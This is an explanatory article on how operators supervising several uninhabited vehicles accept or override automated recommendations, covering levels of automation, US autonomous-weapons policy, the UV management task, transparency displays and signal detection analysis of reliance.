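# Why operators of multiple uninhabited vehicles accept or override automated recommendations

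## What does a person supervising several uninhabited vehicles do?

An uninhabited vehicle (UV), also called "unmanned" or "uncrewed", is an aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with no person aboard. People elsewhere still have to steer it, watch through its cameras and decide where it goes next. As autopilots and route planners have taken over the steering, armed forces have tried to have one person, the operator, supervise several vehicles. To make this workable, engineers add software called a recommender, which advises the operator which vehicle or plan to use. The operator then accepts the recommendation, overrides it, or lets it run.

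In a hypothetical mission, an operator guards a harbour with three small aircraft, two ground vehicles and a boat. Radar picks up an unidentified dinghy heading for the fuel pier, and the recommender proposes sending aircraft 2, which is the closest. But aircraft 2 is the only vehicle watching the main gate, and its battery is down to a quarter. Aircraft 3 would arrive forty seconds later and leave nothing uncovered. The operator will catch this only by looking at the battery levels and the task list before pressing "accept". Researchers call this step verification, which means checking a recommendation against the raw task information before deciding. It might take ten seconds, during which nobody is watching the other vehicles.

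### From flying to assigning

The work has four layers. The lowest is flying or driving, which means holding speed, heading and height against wind or rough ground, with corrections every few moments. The second is navigation, which covers which points to pass through, which areas to avoid, and when to arrive. The third is the payload, usually a camera or other sensor that somebody has to point and whose pictures somebody has to interpret. The highest is mission management, which covers the group's goal, each vehicle's tasks, and what happens when the plan fails.

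In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Mary Cummings and colleagues (2007) drew the control of several uninhabited vehicles as a set of nested loops, with payload and mission management together in the outermost one. Each outer loop depends on the ones inside it. For example, an aircraft cannot carry out a search plan if it cannot hold its course. A person who has to hand-fly one aircraft has almost no attention left for a second, so one operator can supervise several vehicles only if machines handle the inner loops.

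A person supervising several uninhabited vehicles assigns them to tasks and checks plans for problems with fuel, timing and gaps in coverage. The operator also handles exceptions, such as a lost radio link, a failed sensor, or an urgent new task that arrives when every vehicle is busy. Automation has taken over only part of the payload work, and many operators still have to read imagery at the same time.

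Supervising several vehicles is less work than flying them, but it is not easy. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the general problem in industrial plants. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, including the rare and difficult cases. That person then has less practice at handling those cases and a poorer sense of what the system has been doing. For example, an operator who has not steered one of the aircraft all morning may not know that its battery is low.

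The research on this job grew out of military human factors programmes, which study how people and equipment work together. Early large military drones needed a crew for each aircraft, and the armed forces wanted one person to be able to control several aircraft instead. NATO's research organisation set up expert groups on the problem. One published *Uninhabited Military Vehicles (UMVs)* in 2007, on the human factors of using such vehicles to augment a force. Another published *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems* in 2012, which covered research methods as well as interfaces for controlling several vehicles at once. The change of title fairly reflects a shift in the problem from operating a vehicle at a distance to supervising a group of them.

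### Supervisory control and levels of automation

The standard name for this arrangement is supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who did most to develop the idea, defined it as a person giving a computer instructions from time to time and receiving information back, while the computer controls the physical process through its own sensors and motors. In *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992), he divided the supervisor's job into planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the result. Accepting or overriding a recommendation is partly planning and partly intervening, which is one reason experiments on it can look so different from one another.

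A computer's level of automation is how much it does on its own. Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-step scale for it in a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Later writers reworded the scale, and the version below follows the one in common use.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
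| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries out its suggestion |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no part for the person |

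A single level of automation leaves out a lot, though, because designers can automate different functions to different degrees. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. In the harbour, software might fuse the radar tracks and rank the threats without human involvement, propose a vehicle at level 5, then fly the approved route by itself. An operator with full authority over the choice of vehicle could still be relying on a threat ranking that nobody has checked. We therefore need to know both whether the operator may override the advice and what they can see that did not pass through the software that produced it.

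### Approving, vetoing and standing aside

Policy papers and news reports more often use cruder terms. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot take an action until a person has decided on it. With a human *on the loop*, the system can act by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human *out of the loop*, the system acts and no one can intervene in time. These phrases describe authority over a particular action, so the same operator can be in the loop for releasing a weapon, on the loop for reassigning aircraft, and out of the loop for avoiding collisions.

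Human factors researchers use two more precise terms, which Charles Billings of NASA set out for airliner cockpits in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). Under **management by consent** (level 5 in the table), the system carries out a recommendation only if the operator approves it. If it recommends sending aircraft 3 to the pier, the aircraft stays where it is until the operator presses "accept". Under **management by exception** (level 6), the system carries out the recommendation unless the operator vetoes it in time. In the same example, the operator might have fifteen seconds to press "veto" before aircraft 3 leaves.

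Consent and exception differ most when the operator does nothing. Suppose a stuck ground vehicle has the operator's full attention. Under consent, the response waits for approval, so the dinghy reaches the pier unwatched, however good the recommendation was. Under exception, the system treats the operator's silence as agreement and sends aircraft 3, and it would have sent aircraft 2 if the recommender had wrongly picked it. Which arrangement is worse depends on how often the recommender is wrong and how much harm a late response does. Some experiments compare the two directly.

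Most laboratory tasks that researchers describe as "on the loop" require the participant to accept or reject every recommendation, which is closer to consent. This gives clean data because every recommendation gets an explicit answer, but it removes the distinguishing feature of a real on-the-loop system, where silence counts as approval. When an operator in the field lets a plan run, no one can tell from the log whether the operator checked it and agreed, glanced at it, or never saw it. Acceptance rates from the laboratory therefore describe how people judge recommendations they have been made to look at, and are much less informative about recommendations that operators fail to notice.

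### Trust, reliance and their failures

In *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They used "reliance" to mean the behaviour of following the automation's advice or leaving it in charge. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of operators' decisions. An overloaded operator may accept a plan from a recommender they distrust because they have no time to make a better one, and an operator who trusts the recommender may still check its advice because the rules require it.

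In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) supplied the usual names for the two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. For a single recommendation, misuse means accepting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice. An operator can do both in the same hour, so efforts to reduce one can easily increase the other.

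Automation bias, a narrower idea that Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced in 1996, is the tendency to treat an automated cue as a replacement for looking and thinking. It produces errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. Following advice to send aircraft 2 when its low battery is plainly on screen would be an error of commission. Failing to notice the dinghy because the recommender raised no alert would be an error of omission.

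Misuse is defined by its outcome, so a case of misuse does not by itself show automation bias, which is a claim about how the operator reached that outcome. An operator may check the advice carefully and still misjudge it. An operator may also skip the check for good reason. If the recommender is nearly always right and a check takes ten seconds that are urgently needed for another vehicle, accepting the advice unchecked can be the best available policy, even though the operator will occasionally accept a wrong recommendation. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to record what the operator looked at as well as which button the operator pressed.

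### How US defence policy defines a supervised system

Armed forces have written similar distinctions into their rules. The main American text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a November 2012 version. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive's categories depend on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets rather than the weapon's sophistication. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human "in the loop," engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon, with a human "on the loop," can act without that selection while the operator monitors it and can halt it.

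The Pentagon's 2023 guidance, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), classes operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. Operators can override them, but once active, the weapons can select and engage targets with no further input. This is management by exception, as described above. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2023 text also dropped the word "human" before "operator", though the Congressional Research Service was still quoting the older phrase in March 2026.

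The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that American officials have deliberately left flexible. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Its requirements for the interface are more concrete. The display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

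Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The department exempts some operator-supervised systems, including those that engage materiel targets to defend bases or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks. This is understandable, because such attacks leave no time for an operator to consent. But they also leave very little time to veto, so the supervision that defines these systems is most limited in one of the cases the department exempts.

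The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover much of the work in this field, such as assigning surveillance aircraft. It is also unclear how the directive classifies a recommender that plans actions for armed vehicles. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, raises this question about software agents that propose courses of action to commanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself be treated as a weapon system.

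A vehicle's stated category of supervision may also differ from how it is supervised in practice. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop, which is management by exception. The drone can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to make the final decision to engage or abort, which is management by consent.

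It is unconfirmed whether the 2023 text is still in force in October 2026. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and, according to CSIS, to review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported. The memorandum did not cancel the 2023 text, so it stands unless the department has since replaced it. By law the Secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but the notice need not be public. In a letter about the update, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that cut testing short or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement.

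Other military guidance already points toward requiring less human consent. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an NDTV article carrying Bloomberg reporting, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision says that humans currently initiate actions, and it describes future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". Asked about the article, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

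## How do experiments stage and score the decision to accept or override?

Operators in the field often cannot tell whether they were right to override a recommendation, because the recommended vehicle was not also sent for comparison. Experimenters avoid this problem by designing missions with one correct answer. They can then choose the missions on which the recommender is wrong and count how often people notice.

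Much of the recent evidence comes from one such task, the UV management task, which Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have used in a series of studies. The basic mission is the same throughout, though the details vary a little between studies.

### One mission from start to finish

The participant sits at a single monitor and sees an aerial picture of countryside, coast or city. A box marks the area to search. The picture also shows two vehicles, which may be aircraft, ground vehicles or boats, each with a line showing its route to the box. A written mission statement adds some realism but has no bearing on the answer.

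Each vehicle has scores for time to destination, fuel consumption on the way, and discoverability (how easily other people could spot it). The researchers call these capabilities, and lower scores are better on all three. Another window shows the importance of each capability as a percentage, for example 40, 40 and 20.

The participant compares the two vehicles on each capability and adds up the weights of the capabilities on which each is better. How much better makes no difference. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of weights of 45, 45 and 10. A vehicle that is better on both heavy capabilities gets 90, and one that is better on a heavy and the light one gets 55, which is more than the remaining 45, so being better on any two of the three is enough. Missions like this counted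 as hard and made up 60% of the set. On the easy missions, one capability carried most of the weight, as in 80, 10 and 10, so the participant had to compare only one pair of numbers.

Rain, traffic and other environmental factors change the scores. Four yellow symbols mark these factors on the map in every mission, but a factor counts only if its symbol lies on a vehicle's route. A letter beside the symbol shows which capability the factor affects, and a number with a plus or minus sign shows by how much. An alerts window repeats this information in words. The participant therefore has everything needed to solve the mission without help.

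The recommender does the same calculation and presents its choice as Plan A and the other vehicle as Plan B. The participant has to accept Plan A or pick Plan B before a countdown ends. Gegoff and colleagues allowed 60 seconds, while Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, allowed 25 and scored a missing response as wrong. After each mission, the screen shows whether the recommender and the participant were each right, so participants can learn roughly how often the recommender fails. The instructions describe its reliability only in words, such as "highly reliable" but not perfect.

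Experiments can also vary when the advice appears. In the first experiment of *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants viewed the map, weights and environmental factors for six seconds before the vehicles' scores and the recommendation appeared. In the second, everything was on screen from the start. The preview let participants judge how hard the mission was before they saw the recommendation.

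A session lasts two to two and a half hours. Participants, mostly students, watch a training presentation, practise 20 missions without the recommender, and then complete between 120 and 200 missions. They can earn a small bonus for good performance. The task leaves out much of what a real operator has to handle, including other simultaneous work.

### How the recommender goes wrong

The recommender errs either by leaving out an environmental factor on a vehicle's route or by including the factor but adding or subtracting the wrong amount. Gegoff and colleagues call an error consequential if it leads the recommender to recommend the wrong vehicle, and inconsequential if the recommended vehicle is still the right one.

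The researchers deliberately include harmless errors, which are mistakes in the recommender's figures that leave its recommendation correct. Without them, a participant could always be right by overriding whenever the figures contained a mistake. In the 2025 study by Tatasciore and colleagues, the recommender was right on 80% of missions, and 10% of those correct recommendations contained a harmless error. A block of 50 missions therefore had about ten wrong recommendations and four correct ones with faulty figures. Someone who found every error and overrode each time would still get 46 of the 50 right, or 92%.

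### Low, medium and high transparency

Transparency is how much the display shows about the recommender's goals, reasoning and projected outcomes. Designers often divide it into the three levels of the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Level 1 covers what the automation is trying to do and what it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal. Level 3 covers what is likely to happen if the operator follows the advice, and how uncertain that is. The levels follow Mica Endsley's older account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is going on, understands it, and anticipates what comes next.

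The Western Australian group built three displays with the model as a rough guide:

- **Low transparency** (Level 1) is a table with a row for each capability, and the rows are taller for capabilities with more weight. The percentages are already on the screen, so the table gives almost no help in finding a mistake.
- **Medium transparency** (Levels 1 and 2) adds labels showing which vehicle the recommender rates "better" and "poorer" on each capability. It also adds bar graphs of the final scores the recommender calculated.
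- **High transparency** (Levels 1 to 3) adds the working. A symbol above a bar shows that the recommender included an environmental factor, and a number shows how much it added or subtracted. A green outline marks the better vehicle on each capability.

Both Tatasciore studies compared low-transparency with high-transparency displays, whereas Gegoff and colleagues compared medium with high in 2023, having dropped the low display because it had done badly in earlier research. A benefit of "high transparency" can therefore come from adding both the recommender's scores and its working, or from adding only the working to scores already shown.

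The displays also match the SAT levels only loosely. The high display counts as Level 3 because it shows the projected effect of rain or traffic on each vehicle, but the same figures also explain how the recommender reached its answer, which is Level 2. None of the three displays shows how uncertain the projection is, although the model puts uncertainty in Level 3. Findings about high transparency in this task are therefore findings about showing people the recommender's calculations. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested the effect of uncertainty separately, by telling some participants on each mission whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident.

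### A worked example

In an invented mission, time and discoverability each have a weight of 40 and fuel has a weight of 20. Rain on vehicle 2's route adds 8 to its discoverability.

| Capability | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 on the map | Vehicle 2 after the rain | Better vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 40 | 30 | 36 | 36 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 40 | 50 | 45 | 53 | 1 |
| Fuel | 20 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 2 |

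Vehicle 1 wins 80 to 20. Without rain, vehicle 2 would win on discoverability and fuel, and would win overall 60 to 40. The answer depends only on whether the rain raises vehicle 2's discoverability above 50.

The next table shows what happens when the recommender handles the rain in four different ways.

| What the recommender does | Discoverability it gives vehicle 2 | Plan A | What the medium display shows | What the high display adds |
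|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 8 | 53 | Vehicle 1 (right) | A bar of 53; vehicle 1 "better" | Rain symbol and +8 |
| Adds 6 | 51 | Vehicle 1 (right, harmless error) | A bar of 51; vehicle 1 "better" | Rain symbol and +6 |
| Adds 4 | 49 | Vehicle 2 (wrong) | A bar of 49; vehicle 2 "better" | Rain symbol and +4 |
| Leaves out the rain | 45 | Vehicle 2 (wrong) | A bar of 45; vehicle 2 "better" | No rain symbol and no added number |

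The low display shows the same two tall rows and one short row in all four cases. A participant who has only this display must find the rain on the map, add 8 to 45, and compare the result with 50.

With the medium display, the participant can see the recommender's score of 49 but still has to work out that it should be 53. With the high display, the participant only has to notice that the graph shows +4 where the map shows +8, which is easier than doing the sum. A missing factor may be harder to catch, since the participant has to notice that a symbol on the map has no counterpart on the graph. With every display, the participant still has to look at the map, because errors in the graph's figures can't be detected from the graph alone.

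Finding the error does not always justify an override. A participant who sees +6 instead of +8 should still accept Plan A, because 51 and 53 are both above 50.

Under the task's scoring rule, a vehicle gets the full 40 points for being ahead by a single unit, so a small mistake can reverse the answer. If the task used a weighted average of the scores instead, vehicle 1 would come out at 44.0 and vehicle 2, with the faulty +4, at 45.0. The recommender would still pick vehicle 1, and the error would be harmless.

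### What the scores count

Researchers score correct and wrong recommendations separately. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct recommendations that the participant accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the participant overrides. The false alarm rate, F, measures misuse. It is the share of wrong recommendations that the participant accepts, or one minus the correct rejection rate. The term "false alarm" comes from perception experiments, where it means reporting a signal that was not there.

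Some studies define a hit more strictly. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) also asked participants whether the recommender's information was accurate, and counted a hit only if the participant accepted the right plan and answered that question correctly. Suppose the recommender in the invented mission mistakenly adds 6 for the rain but still correctly proposes vehicle 1. A participant who accepts without noticing the mistake scores a hit under the usual definition but not under theirs. A low hit rate in that study may therefore not be due entirely to disuse, because some participants may have accepted good advice but misjudged the figures behind it.

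They also defined reliability more strictly, calling the recommender reliable on a mission only if both its plan and its information were correct. A recommender that they describe as 65% reliable can therefore name the right vehicle on more than 65% of missions. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) scored the choice of vehicle and the judgement of the information separately. Participants first chose a vehicle, then had three seconds on a new screen to say whether the information had been accurate.

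Correct rejection rates are less precise than hit rates because wrong recommendations are rarer. In a block of 50 missions with an 80% reliable recommender, there are 40 chances to score a hit and 10 to score a correct rejection. One different decision moves the correct rejection rate by 10 percentage points but the hit rate by 2.5. This lower precision may partly explain why a study finds that a display improved hit rates but not correct rejection rates.

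Decision time is also hard to interpret, because faster decisions can mean either that checking has become easier or that people are doing less of it. The Western Australian studies calculate it from correct decisions only, so the average excludes cases where someone quickly accepts wrong advice, but is lowered when someone quickly accepts correct advice without checking it. To tell whether people are checking more easily or checking less, both Gegoff and colleagues and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest tracking participants' eyes or hiding information until the participant uncovers it.

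### Separating good judgement from a habit of agreeing

Neither rate by itself shows how well a person tells good advice from bad. An operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate. Suppose one operator accepts 92% of correct recommendations and 35% of wrong ones, while another accepts 88% and 30%. The first uses more of the good advice but catches less of the bad, so it is hard to tell from these figures which is the better judge.

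Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyze decisions like these. Its main contribution, according to Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), is to separate how well people discriminate from how readily they say yes. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Correct recommendations look sounder on average, but the impressions vary, so some wrong recommendations look better than some correct ones. The operator accepts any recommendation that looks sound enough to pass a personal threshold.

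If we draw the impressions as two overlapping bell curves, one for wrong recommendations and one for correct ones, two measures describe the operator:

- **Sensitivity**, or d-prime (d′), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Zero means that the operator cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice at all.
- **Response bias**, or c, is how far the operator's threshold lies from the point midway between the curves. A negative value means the operator leans toward agreeing, and a positive value means a lean toward disagreeing.

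Researchers calculate both from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, the centre of the curve, and z(0.92) is 1.405. For the first operator, z(0.35) is −0.385, so d′ is 1.405 + 0.385 = 1.79 and c is −0.5 × (1.405 − 0.385) = −0.51. The same steps for the second operator give the figures below.

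| Operator | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92 | 0.35 | 1.79 | −0.51 |
| Second | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.70 | −0.33 |

The two operators differ mostly in how willing they are to accept advice. The first accepts it noticeably more often but is hardly any better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

These values are close to those of real participants. In the 2024 study by Tatasciore and colleagues, average hit rates ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 across conditions, and correct rejection rates were 0.72 or 0.73. Average d′ ranged from 1.79 to 2.18, and c from −0.23 to −0.40. Calculating d′ from the average rates gives a somewhat lower value than the paper reports. Because z is nonlinear, the average of many people's d′ differs from the d′ of their average rates.

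The formulas fail when a participant accepts every correct recommendation or none of the wrong ones, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The Western Australian group replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of missions with that type of recommendation (correct or wrong). The highest possible d′ therefore depends on the length of the block. A perfect participant would score about 3.9 over 50 missions with an 80% reliable recommender, and about 4.5 over 100 missions with a 75% reliable one. Comparisons of d′ between studies need care when many participants are close to perfect.

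Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is independent of bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and that yes-or-no answers cannot show whether they are. Researchers would need graded answers, such as ratings of how confident a participant is that Plan A is right.

The assumption is questionable here because people may check some recommendations and accept others unchecked. Suppose a participant never makes a mistake when checking, but checks only half of the missions in a 50-mission block and accepts the rest. They would accept every correct recommendation and half of the wrong ones, giving a d′ of 2.24 and a c of −1.12. If they checked 70% of missions, d′ would rise to 2.77 and c would move to −0.86, so they would appear more sensitive even though their skill at checking had not changed. A change in d′ can therefore come from checking more often as well as from checking better.

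### When leaning toward agreement is the best policy

If a recommender is usually right, an operator who is unsure should usually accept its advice, so a negative c is not necessarily a fault, even though it is called "bias". Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, explain that the best threshold depends on how hard the two cases are to tell apart, how common each one is, and the benefit or harm of each outcome.

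*Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a neuroscience paper on monkeys, gives the best c as ln(β)/d′. If both kinds of error are equally bad, β is the chance that the advice is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. With an 80% reliable recommender, β is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the best c for the first operator is ln(0.25)/1.79, or about −0.77. That operator's actual c was −0.51, so on these assumptions they should agree with the recommender more often than they do.

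The next table shows what different policies would achieve over 100 missions, 80 with correct advice and 20 with wrong advice. The calculations are illustrative and do not come from any published study.

| Policy | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 80.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| First operator's sensitivity, no lean (c = 0) | 65.2 | 16.3 | 81.5 |
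| Second operator | 70.4 | 14.0 | 84.4 |
| First operator | 73.6 | 13.0 | 86.6 |
| First operator's sensitivity, best lean (c = −0.77) | 76.2 | 11.0 | 87.2 |

The first operator gets 86.6% of missions right, compared with 80% for accepting every recommendation, so their judgement helps. With the same sensitivity but no lean toward accepting or overriding, they would get only 81.5%, barely better than accepting everything. The best policy overrides only 11 of the 20 wrong recommendations, so an experimenter who looked only at correct rejections would rate it the worst of the four policies that involve judgement.

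Performance with a recommender can be compared with how well people do alone, as well as with the result of accepting every recommendation. In their 2025 study, Gegoff and colleagues had the same participants work with and without a recommender that was right on 82.5% of missions. Participants chose the right vehicle on 85% of missions without its recommendations and 89% with them. People and recommender together did better than either did alone, although most participants could see the recommender's graphs in both conditions.

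Treating the two errors as equally harmful is a strong assumption for military work. Sending a clearly visible vehicle past someone who is looking for it could be far worse than turning down a slightly better one. If accepting wrong advice does four times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, this exactly cancels the four-to-one odds that the recommender is right, and the best c is zero. Of the two hypothetical operators, the first wrongly accepts 7 recommendations and wrongly rejects 6.4 in every 100 missions, while the second wrongly accepts 6 and wrongly rejects 9.6. The second is the better choice only if a wrong acceptance does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

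People may not find the best threshold even when they know the costs. Lynn and colleagues note that participants in signal detection experiments do not easily adjust their thresholds to the payoffs. Operators would also have to adjust to how often the recommender is right. With equal costs and the first operator's sensitivity, the best threshold (c) is about −0.35 when the advice is right 65% of the time and about −1.23 at 90%.

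## How does the reliability of the advice change what operators do with it?

Operators can respond to more reliable advice by requiring less evidence before they agree with it, but they can also respond by checking it less. If they stop checking altogether, they cannot tell a wrong recommendation from a correct one, wherever they set their threshold for agreement.

### What a check is worth

People who supervise machines cannot look at everything, and engineers have built models of what they choose to look at. Gegoff and colleagues took their predictions from these models of supervisory monitoring. The basic idea is that people are more likely to look at something if they expect it to be useful, and less likely if looking is costly. For a recommendation, we can write this as:

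value of checking = (chance the advice is wrong) × (chance the check reveals it) × (harm avoided) − (cost of the check)

Suppose a check takes ten seconds and always reveals an error if there is one. The operator then spends an average of about 29 seconds on checks per error found if the recommender is wrong on 35% of missions, 100 seconds if it is wrong on 10%, and nearly 17 minutes if it is wrong on 1%. Some theorists therefore argue that operators who check a reliable recommender less are adapting sensibly. However, these operators also accept a larger share of the wrong advice they receive.

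The same models predict more checking, slower decisions, a heavier workload and lower trust when the recommender is poor. Gegoff and colleagues add that excessive checking can lead people to reject good advice. This can happen because people make mistakes when they check. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students practising without the recommender chose the right vehicle on 82 to 84% of missions. If someone that accurate worked out every answer alone and overrode the recommender whenever it disagreed, they would reject about one in six correct recommendations.

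### Trust in the recommender and confidence in oneself

An override improves the outcome only if the operator is right and the recommender is wrong, so operators have to judge their own ability as well as the recommender's. According to earlier research that Gegoff and colleagues cite, people rely on automation more when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. For example, a novice who would get 70% of decisions right alone has good reason to follow a recommender they believe is right 80% of the time, but an expert who would get 95% right has good reason to be wary of it.

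In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants decided whether two face images showed the same person, with advice from a simulated facial recognition system. Accuracy improved more among participants whose trust in automation was high relative to their self-confidence. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that participants who trusted the system were more likely to endorse its errors.

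It is less clear whether trust connects reliability to reliance. In theory, people trust a reliable system and therefore rely on it. But Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass note in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* that some experiments confirm this and others contradict it. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that reliance also depends on how risky the decision is and how well the person could do the task alone, which may explain the mixed results.

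### When advice informs a decision and when it triggers one

Operators can accept a recommendation after studying the map and using the advice to choose between closely matched plans, or they can accept it without studying the map at all. Psychologists try to distinguish these cases with evidence accumulation models, which use both the speed and accuracy of people's decisions.

*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) applied one of these models to air traffic control. Participants watched two aircraft converge and had eight seconds to say whether they would conflict, meaning come within five nautical miles of each other. The model treats this decision as a race between two counters, one for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". Each counter rises as the person takes in evidence for that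 answer, and the first to reach its threshold determines the response. A cautious person sets the thresholds higher, which makes decisions slower but more accurate.

Advice can affect the race in two ways. It can speed up the counter for the recommended answer (excitation) or slow down the counter for the other answer (inhibition). Strong enough excitation could push the recommended answer's counter over its threshold before the person has looked at the aircraft. Inhibition alone cannot do this, because the recommended answer still needs evidence from the screen to win.

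Twenty-four participants each made 2,400 decisions, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. The researchers chose 90% to roughly match people's accuracy without an aid. They compared each type of aided decision with similar unaided decisions.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the aid | Time for a correct answer alone | Time for a correct answer with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
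| Aid is right | 89% | 94% | 2.03 s | 2.08 s |
| Aid is wrong | 89% | 73% | 2.02 s | 2.48 s |

Good advice made people more accurate but no faster, whereas bad advice made them less accurate and slower. Inhibition would produce this pattern, because wrong advice holds back the correct answer and the person needs more time to reach it. The fitted model also showed a strong inhibition effect and only a weak excitation effect. In simulations from the model, inhibition accounted for most of the aid's benefits and most of its harms. Participants who showed more excitation tended to lose more accuracy when the aid was wrong.

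Strickland and colleagues had discouraged blind acceptance, which may partly explain why excitation was weak. Participants gained a point toward a bonus for each correct decision, lost nine for accepting wrong advice, and lost one for rejecting correct advice. They did not know the exact penalties, but they had been warned that accepting wrong advice would lose them substantially more points. Even so, they seem to have relied on the aid too much. At the average rates in the table, they would earn about 0.62 points per decision, compared with about 0.69 if they had ignored the aid and stayed at 89% accuracy. The aid raised their overall accuracy to about 92%, but it also led them to make more of the errors that carried the largest penalty.

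Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, then varied the aid's reliability in a similar task. When the aid was right 75% of the time, its advice mostly influenced how participants processed the evidence and counted for little as evidence itself. When it was right 95% of the time, participants treated the advice directly as evidence for the recommended answer. They also trusted the 95% aid more, and those who treated the advice more directly as evidence tended to report more trust.

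This is good evidence that reliability changes how advice influences people, as well as how much. It does not show whether people respond to the aid's reliability itself or to whether the aid is more accurate than they are. If the participants were about as accurate alone as those in 2021, the 75% aid was less accurate than they were and the 95% aid was more accurate. The findings also may not apply to choosing a vehicle, because the 2021 participants typically answered in about two seconds, whereas people in the UV management task usually take ten seconds or more and have to compare several numbers. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, a 2026 tutorial, extends the model by combining it with a model of how people remember to do something later while busy with another task.

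### Why people gain less from an aid than they could

A person and an automated aid that make different mistakes can do better together than either does alone. Suppose each has a d′ of 2 and no bias, which makes each right 84% of the time on a task with two equally common answers. If their errors are independent and the person gives each opinion the right weight, their combined d′ is the square root of 2² + 2², or 2.83, and together they would be right 92% of the time.

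People usually fall short of this. In the face-matching study, average accuracy with the aid was lower than the aid's accuracy alone, even among participants who said they trusted it. They lost accuracy by failing to correct the aid's errors and by overturning some of its correct decisions. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* links this shortfall to work by Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley on how inefficiently people combine an aid's judgement with their own.

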